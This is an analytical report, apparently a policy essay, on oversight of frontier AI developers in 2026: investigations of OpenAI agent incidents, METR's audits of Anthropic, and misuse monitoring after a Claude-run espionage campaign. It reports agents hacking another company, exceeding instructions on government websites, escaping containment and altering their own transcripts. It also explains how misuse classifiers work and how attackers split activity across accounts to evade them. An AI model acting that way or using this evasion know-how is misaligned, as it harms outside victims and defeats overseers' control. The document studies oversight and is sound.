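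This is an honest admission, but readers can't tell which passages the pressure affected. The published findings still describe hundreds of agents knowingly attacking another company, so any softening is more likely to be in the wording or in what the investigators chose not to contest. The same pressure would affect any investigator, however honest, who needs a company's goodwill to be invited back.

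### Should AI have air-accident investigators?

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, was among the critics of the arrangement. Some critics want investigators to have powers like those of plane crash investigators. Others objected to the lack of any legal duty. Public Citizen complained in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), sent in July, that companies can run consequential tests of frontier systems without enforceable standards for containment or independent oversight. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had made its disclosures and given the outsiders access voluntarily.

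METR replies that involving independent researchers early is very valuable, and that OpenAI's openness sets an excellent precedent. The Decoder reported in July that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them in depth, ideally using independent researchers. METR's position is reasonable given the options. Nobody outside OpenAI had an evident right to the transcripts, so the realistic alternative in August was probably no outside report at all. But the precedent depends on the company's consent, so it is weakest when a company has the most to hide.

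In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents. It decides what to examine, can compel people to hand over records and testify, and takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. The airline and the manufacturer supply technical experts, but the board directs the investigation and writes the final report. It can publish trade secrets when safety requires it, after hearing the company's objections. A board like this could have questioned the staff who were on call on 27 June, traced the warnings back to May and decided for itself how much of the agents' reasoning to publish.

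The board cannot fine an airline or order changes, and American law keeps its final reports out of lawsuits for damages. These limits make it easier for people to admit mistakes. An AI equivalent would probably need similar limits, or company lawyers would advise employees to say as little as possible.

Unlike a plane crash, an AI incident can go unnoticed even by the developer. OpenAI learned of its own incident only after the victim had announced it. Even an investigator with strong powers would therefore need a duty to report incidents. Flight recorders also have to survive a crash and store data in an established form, while OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for individual actions and the agents had altered some of the transcripts. Requiring developers to keep complete logs where agents can't reach them would help any investigator, with or without new legal powers.

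Speed is another difficulty, because crash investigations often take a year or more. METR and Redwood published four weeks after their first visit, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a week after that. If the report had arrived a year later, developers would have been training very different models. A statutory body could publish preliminary findings within weeks, as crash investigators often do, but it would need the staff and computing power to analyse a thousand enormous transcripts.

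Aviation safety relies on voluntary reporting as well as compulsion. American pilots, for example, can confidentially report near misses to a program run by NASA. A similar mix might preserve what METR values. The law could require an independent investigation when a developer's agents break into another company, while voluntary arrangements cover the far more common cases in which nobody outside the developer was harmed.

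### The pauses in training and the Senate hearing

In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That overhead gives a developer a reason to monitor only the work it considers most dangerous, which is roughly how the July tests ran without these monitors.

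OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI did not confirm this. The company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

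Axios reported on 26 September that tens of thousands of incidents were under review. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the typical incident was, because it could reflect a great deal of bad behaviour or a search that counted every minor breach of instructions. A board of investigators could examine only a tiny fraction of the incidents.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the pause to a different event. On 20 September, an internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment, and OpenAI's kill switch had failed. The escape is more worrying than the summer's incidents on government websites because it came after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation and faster intervention. OpenAI later reported that it could halt a research model within 35 seconds. This addresses the kill switch failure, but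 it would not have helped on 27 June, when the people on call saw no need to stop anything.

By then, members of Congress were asking for details that the August reports had left out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless". He also complained that the company had redacted many important details from its account, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). TechSpot reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked separately about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on the independent investigators. These questions address the oversight failures much more directly than the seven that METR and Redwood had agreed to answer.

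Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on AI agent attacks on 30 September. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. A lawsuit filed the day before had already brought part of that issue to court. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified about the incident and about similar behaviour across the industry. In his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman declined an invitation to the hearing. The senators therefore could not question him about OpenAI's response, which METR had agreed not to investigate.

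## METR inside Anthropic: what an outside audit can establish

METR's work at Anthropic has been slower and deeper than its work at OpenAI, where it had six days, seven agreed questions and an incident to explain. In about a year, METR went from reviewing one document to having six people in Anthropic's offices with access close to an employee's. The relationship is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a frontier developer and how much they can tell everyone else.

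### What an audit should cover

Most of the thinking about what such work should look like comes from the January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI companies. Under the proposal, auditors verify whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information.

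On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, an auditor could have verified whether the biological-weapons classifiers ran on all the contractors' traffic, and would have found that they did not. Deciding whether the vendors screened those contractors well enough would have been an evaluation, because someone would first have had to choose a standard.

The same case illustrates the argument for auditing the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Testing Claude Mythos Preview would not have shown that a contractor's key could give access to it. Their proposal therefore covers a company's software, computing hardware and decision-making. It addresses four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction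 to AI.

An audit can still be shallow, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels cost more and take longer because the auditors check more claims themselves.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can judge | Could the company deceive them? | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of one system | Yes | Yes, the best existing practice |
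| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company | Yes, with more effort | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checks | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Only with difficulty | No |
| AAL-4 | As little as possible on trust | The same full range | No, at least on anything material | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. They reason that scrutiny should rise with the danger, and that the top two levels need technical methods that nobody had yet developed.

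Three METR employees, including its president, Chris Painter, are among the proposal's many co-authors, so METR helped write the standard one would now use to judge it. METR has also declined to be called an auditor in the past, and it mostly calls its work reviews, evaluations or assessments. What it did first seems to justify that caution.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's first job was to check the argument in the pilot report, from the summer of 2025, which dealt with sabotage, meaning a model that secretly works against the people using it. For its review that October, METR received three kinds of non-public evidence: documents that Anthropic already had, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. All three came from Anthropic, although interviews allow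 follow-up questions.

In March 2026 METR also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, so METR could comment on what Anthropic planned to leave out of the public one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, asked for more analysis in places, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

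METR's next review was less favorable to Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. On 8 May, METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of the trouble came from Anthropic's survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter in a small survey, but more importantly, the mistake suggests that nobody had checked the count carefully.

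METR's deeper objection was to Anthropic's reasoning, which considered whether AI could fully take over research but overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before then. By November, that possibility was the main subject of METR's work at Anthropic.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it had since tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. The absence of such reports is some evidence for a model on general sale, since thousands of companies would have had reason to try.

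A pass-or-fail audit would have passed this report, and readers would not have learned that its argument was faulty. The argument matters because Anthropic will use it again for stronger models, and its conclusion may be false for them. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text and published a second review that anticipated the changes. It also kept the first review online and told readers to prefer that one, so anyone can see what Anthropic originally wrote.

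The two reviews also had limits. In the updated version, METR said that Anthropic's case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this out. METR also reviewed only the section on automated research, so it was unlikely to catch that the February report had failed to treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk at all.

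According to METR's *Updates*, a member of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is stronger evidence than a document review can give, because whether a vulnerability exists doesn't depend on what the company believes about its monitoring.

### Four companies at once

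In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each developer "as an entity", rather than for individual models, and to combine the results into a picture of the industry. It piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents used inside the companies developing them might deliberately cause harm there. METR organised the report around whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. According to METR's posts about the pilot, collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence of how well the companies controlled their agents.

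METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence went into the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself. METR stated at the top that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

Covering four rivals in one report lets METR compare them, which it couldn't do by auditing only one. If one company withholds something that the other three provide, METR, at least, can see that the refusal is unusual and ask why. A joint report also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a general weakness as somebody else's problem. But the pilot covered only a month, and four months later agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

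### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". The company's stated aim was to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what Anthropic itself understands. By then Anthropic had also signed the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

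EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. An embedded evaluator can do things that a visitor can't, which by Anthropic's description include watching a model develop during training, following decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talking to employees directly. Someone who works in the building may also overhear things that an outsider who receives documents wouldn't think to ask about, such as a test that failed last week.

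Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, sensibly pointed out that access alone isn't enough, and that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face has an interest here, since it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that tested gpt-oss, is already working with Anthropic.

Deeper access also makes METR a more valuable target. The key whose theft METR disclosed in August worked only on public models, but an embedded evaluator's credentials could give a thief access to much more.

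This was a large change even from the previous month. On 1 September METR (2026) had published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final wording. That process is reasonable for a paragraph in another organization's document, but it would be a poor way to write an audit.

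### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's most in-depth work at Anthropic began before the October announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

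AI that speeds up AI research could produce a feedback loop in which each model helps build a stronger successor more quickly. This is hard to study from outside because companies use models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) singles out one especially useful kind of data in the assessment, the dates on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With these dates, METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

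Those models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. With the internal models added, that argument no longer fits the data. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in its full form.)

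The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the figure, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choices METR had to make in the analysis. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

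After considering all this with the interviews and the unpublished evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and gradable answers, like those in benchmarks, whereas much of research consists of deciding what to try next.

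### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as the biggest. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, Anthropic would still have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

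In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it could still be consistent with an overall twofold speedup. Suppose, using an invented figure, that AI speeds up 55% of the work of building a model by a factor of 12 and does nothing for the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half as long as before.

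The estimate seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is modest evidence for the estimate, since people who expect a small speedup have less reason to look for a large one.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own warning line?

Alongside the assessment, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a.figure above two plausible. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that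 one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both phrases are accurate, but 1.97 is too close to two to measure the difference reliably, and the public phrasing put the company on the favorable side of the threshold. This may be the clearest example of how access to a private document helps, because an outsider with only the public report could not have noticed how close the figure was.

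METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arises.

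Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not one of the assessment's main authors, went further. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra read the assessment together with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

METR's review appeared sixteen weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made about as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in thirty-two weeks. METR spent most of the sixteen weeks doing careful work, and the review was not slow by the standards of financial audits or air-crash reports, but it described models that Anthropic had already begun to replace. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay because they could start checking a company's report before it is finished.

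A stricter release decision would have made little difference, because the acceleration came from models that Anthropic's own staff were using. Withholding those models from customers would not have stopped that use.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with an unusual warning that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also say that Anthropic had redacted information and whether a finding depended on what was missing, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

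Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR concluded that it had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. This is probably the most alarming finding in the report, and the public cannot check it. The published benchmark figures are the part of the case that METR was allowed to make openly, so readers have not yet seen its better arguments, whether or not they find the figures convincing.

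Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. The reason is a decent one, because an account of exactly how a company doubled its pace would help other companies do the same, and someone worried about the pace should not want that. But publishing the account would also take away Anthropic's commercial advantage, and a reader cannot tell which of the two considerations led to a given redaction. METR reported Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and added that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

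Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued against this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead act more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Rival developers could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the argument, and everyone could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone being able to tell.

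The last point is the strongest, but the November assessment complicates it. METR did nearly everything Cotra asks of an evaluator and still could not show its best evidence. After the four-company pilot, METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important. In the November assessment, with far deeper access, it had to say nearly the opposite. Two engagements are too few to establish a trend, but there is reason to expect one, because the most informative evidence about a company is often what its competitors would most like to have.

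One option is to give the full text to people with authority who do not build AI. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports but want complete ones to go to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. On 27 November a committee of the UK Parliament asked for the full text. Letting legislators read it in confidence would not speed up any rival developer, so Anthropic's stated reason is a weak ground for refusing them. Outside scientists would still have to rely on someone else's reading of the text.

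### How independent is METR?

In September 2026 the writer SE Gyges published a piece titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The answer depends on the financial and personal ties between the two organizations, who controls the text, and who can end the arrangement. METR does better on some of these than on others.

METR's independence is strongest in its funding. It relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August. The companies do give METR free tokens for using their models, which it used mostly to analyse data in the November assessment. But Chan and Huamani add that METR also uses tokens from developers for its research and engineering, so the gifts support more than the audits.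 Losing them would be expensive, though METR could probably survive on its donations.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French report on the October announcement, stressed that Anthropic could not veto METR's publications, while EconoTimes stressed that the company could require redactions. Both are right. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing or tell it what to conclude, and Brinsa writes that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic can remove any non-public information, which is a broad right when nearly everything of interest is non-public. METR's right to announce that Anthropic has used this power keeps it from working like a veto, because heavy redaction now draws headlines, as it did for Anthropic.

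METR's position is weakest on access. Anthropic invited it in and could decline individual requests during the November work, although METR received more access than it had expected. An evaluator that depends on an invitation has a reason to stay welcome, as METR and Redwood admitted about their report on OpenAI. Anthropic also has a reason to continue, since it has publicly promised to have embedded evaluators and would have to explain their departure. But this incentive rests on reputation, and a company under enough pressure can decide to accept the damage.

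Personal ties also link METR to Anthropic. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, and became independent in late 2023. In 2022 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the centre. One of the funder's chief executives at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive. For years, people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI formed a small community, and they now work at AI developers, evaluators and foundations.

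None of this shows that anyone influenced a finding. It is more likely that people who share a background tend to find the same things alarming or normal, and an outside evaluator might ask about something that never occurred to either side. METR's record partly eases this concern. In May it told Anthropic that the company's argument did not hold up, and in November that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning line. The November finding came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, though investors may have taken "twice as fast" as good news.

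Brundage and colleagues would go further than METR's voluntary disclosures. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships. They also want standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A separate body would check the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

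### The Accenture agreement

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 18 September 2026) announced that Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share alone is about 14 times what METR raised in its six months of fundraising.

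The best argument for the agreement is scale. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on one question at one developer. If the industry wants several evaluators inside every frontier company, it will need thousands of trained staff, and a large consulting firm like Accenture knows how to recruit them. Accenture also knows how ordinary businesses use AI, which METR has less reason to study.

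Accenture's independence is much harder to defend. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic and Accenture had announced a commercial partnership in December 2025. They would jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design products based on Claude, and Accenture's clients could ask their account team about deploying Claude. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses adopt Claude, and a serious finding by its evaluators could hurt its own sales.

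Accountancy firms have long faced the same conflict when they sell advice to the companies they audit. A firm can reduce the conflict by separating the two businesses and ensuring that nobody's bonus in one depends on the other. Accenture is also big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, which gives it some independence that a small firm would lack. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It also says that evaluators do not reduce its accountability. For now, METR's findings deserve more trust than Accenture's would on the same evidence, because METR has less to lose by publishing bad news.

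### Where the engagements fall on the scale

Nobody has officially graded these engagements, so the levels below are a rough judgement based on the definitions of Brundage and colleagues.

| Engagement | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026 | AAL-1 | METR checked arguments about particular risks, largely with material from Anthropic |
| Attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | AAL-1 | The test was direct but covered only some systems |
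| Four-company pilot | AAL-1, with elements of AAL-2 | METR looked at whole companies, but for one kind of risk and for one month |
| Mythos 5.1 assessment | AAL-1 at most | METR relied mainly on Anthropic's data, and Anthropic could edit the text |
| November assessment | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | METR had deep access but examined one question |
| METR's embedded team | Possibly AAL-2 | It depends on what the team may examine |
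| Accenture's embedded team | Too early to place | It has no published findings to judge |

The November assessment is the hardest to place. METR's access to internal metrics, forecasts and researchers went well beyond what AAL-1 requires, and the dispute over "less than two" shows that it did not simply accept Anthropic's account. But METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It also did not set out to examine Anthropic's security, vendors or protections against misuse, and a company that is honest about the pace of its research may still be careless about who has access to its systems.

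None of the engagements comes near the top of the scale. To rule out deception, METR would need to confirm that Anthropic's figures were genuine and complete, either by taking them from the original systems or by checking them against something the company doesn't control. Nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified any data, and it handed over a private report that made its public one look a little too reassuring. But an auditor at AAL-4 would not need to rely on such signs of good faith.

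METR's six employees could now establish more by examining more of the company. An embedded evaluator who asked to see which classifiers were running on which traffic might have found the gap on the contractor platforms in an afternoon, provided the agreement covered vendors.

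## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude: how misuse monitoring works

An embedded evaluator could check that Anthropic's classifiers are running, but classifiers are only the first stage of misuse monitoring. The later stages depend on account records, human investigators and the company's power to ban people. Anthropic used all of them in September 2025, when it discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

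### The campaign

Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercially available programming tool, which can operate other software by itself.

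Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scanning a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in its models, testified to Congress that December. He estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

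The 80 to 90% figure leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software that coordinated Claude's work, and that this was the hardest part. Claude also invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. The figure is therefore better evidence that skilled hackers could attack more targets at once than that unskilled hackers could have run the campaign.

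Anthropic detected the group in mid-September, within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity. It then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations "as appropriate", told the authorities and industry partners, and shared technical evidence with other frontier developers.

Anthropic noticed this campaign itself, whereas an outsider had to tell it about the contractors using Mythos Preview. But two weeks is a long time when, in Anthropic's two published examples, Claude took up to four hours to break in and up to six to empty a database. Anthropic was still finding accounts during its investigation so, going by the company's dates, some may have stayed active for more than three weeks after the first attack.

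### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring starts with classifiers that check requests and replies as they happen. At Anthropic these are versions of Claude that the company has instructed or specially trained to recognise particular violations of its rules. For Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** requests that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware.
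- **High-risk dual use:** work that both criminals and hired testers do, such as developing an exploit.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.
- **Benign:** routine protection, such as installing security updates.

The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. They also block a large fraction of the third as a "safety margin", which lets fewer dangerous requests through but means some honest users are refused.

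The next stage looks for patterns across one or more accounts. Hundreds of slight variations of a refused request are more suspicious together than any one of them is alone. An account that sends several requests per second for hours is also suspicious, because no person can type that fast. Anthropic also uses YARA rules, a standard security tool that searches for text or code typical of known malicious software. Graham testified that one of these automated systems triggered the GTG-1002 investigation, but he did not say which one.

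Human investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who the user is. Their leads also come from partner organisations and public sources, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains. In this case, the operators' targets, network infrastructure and habits pointed to China. The operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. The investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

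Finally, the company can block a message, ban an account, warn the victims, or give other companies indicators of compromise (traces, such as network addresses, that help them recognise the same intruder). Calling the police about an individual user is a harder decision, and was the central one in the Tumbler Ridge case. The company also uses what it learned to improve its classifiers, as Anthropic did after this campaign.

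Banning an account needs more evidence than blocking a message. An honest user can usually rephrase a blocked question, but a mistaken ban may stop a business from working. A developer can therefore let software block messages but want a person to review the case before anyone is banned.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest ones. It finds 99 of the 100 malicious sessions, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, because 0.1% of nearly 10 million is about 10,000. The share of flags that are correct is

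99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

About one flag in 100 is correct, although the detector is very accurate by ordinary standards. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When almost everyone is honest, even a tiny error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

Catching the last malicious session would hardly help, since only 100 of 10,100 flags, about 1%, would still be correct. Wrongly flagging fewer honest sessions helps much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of them, about 9% of its flags would be correct.

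The same detector may be good enough for blocking messages, because only one honest session in 1,000 would get a mistaken refusal, but it would be a terrible basis for automatic bans. Reviewing all 10,099 flags by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 42 working weeks.

### Counting flags by account

Looking at whole accounts instead of single sessions can make the flags much more reliable. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from a million accounts with ten sessions each, and ten of those accounts are malicious. The developer sends an account to a human reviewer only if the detector has flagged at least three of its sessions. All ten malicious accounts will almost certainly qualify. If the detector's mistakes are independent, an honest account has about a one in eight million chance of getting at least three false flags, so the reviewer would probably receive only the ten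 malicious accounts.

In practice, the mistakes are not independent, because a professional tester who breaks into clients' systems with their permission looks like a hacker every day. Suppose that half of the false flags come from 500 such people, whose every session triggers the detector. The reviewer now receives 510 accounts, ten of them malicious, or about one in 51. That share is only twice as high as before, but there are far fewer cases to read. At half an hour per account, one person would need between six and seven weeks to review them.

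Human review improves the result further. If reviewers recognise nine of the ten malicious accounts and mistake 2% of the honest ones for malicious, they will ban nine attackers and ten security workers. About half of the bans are then correct, compared with 1% of the original flags, but the ten security workers still have good reason to appeal.

Suppose the developer already knows that 450 of the 500 security workers are genuine and handles them separately. The reviewers then see only 60 accounts, ten of which are malicious. With the same accuracy, they ban nine attackers and one honest worker. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer that wants to catch hackers should identify honest security professionals.

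Attackers can defeat the account rule by dividing the 100 malicious sessions among 100 accounts, so that no account collects three flags. GTG-1002 used many accounts, each handling small pieces of the attacks that often looked harmless by themselves. To catch a group like that, a developer has to work out which accounts belong together, for instance by looking for shared payment details, network addresses or working hours.

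### Wider access for verified security workers

OpenAI and Anthropic both now check the identities of security workers and give approved ones more freedom. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May it added a limited preview of a specialised model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

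Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which have applied since October:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
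| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

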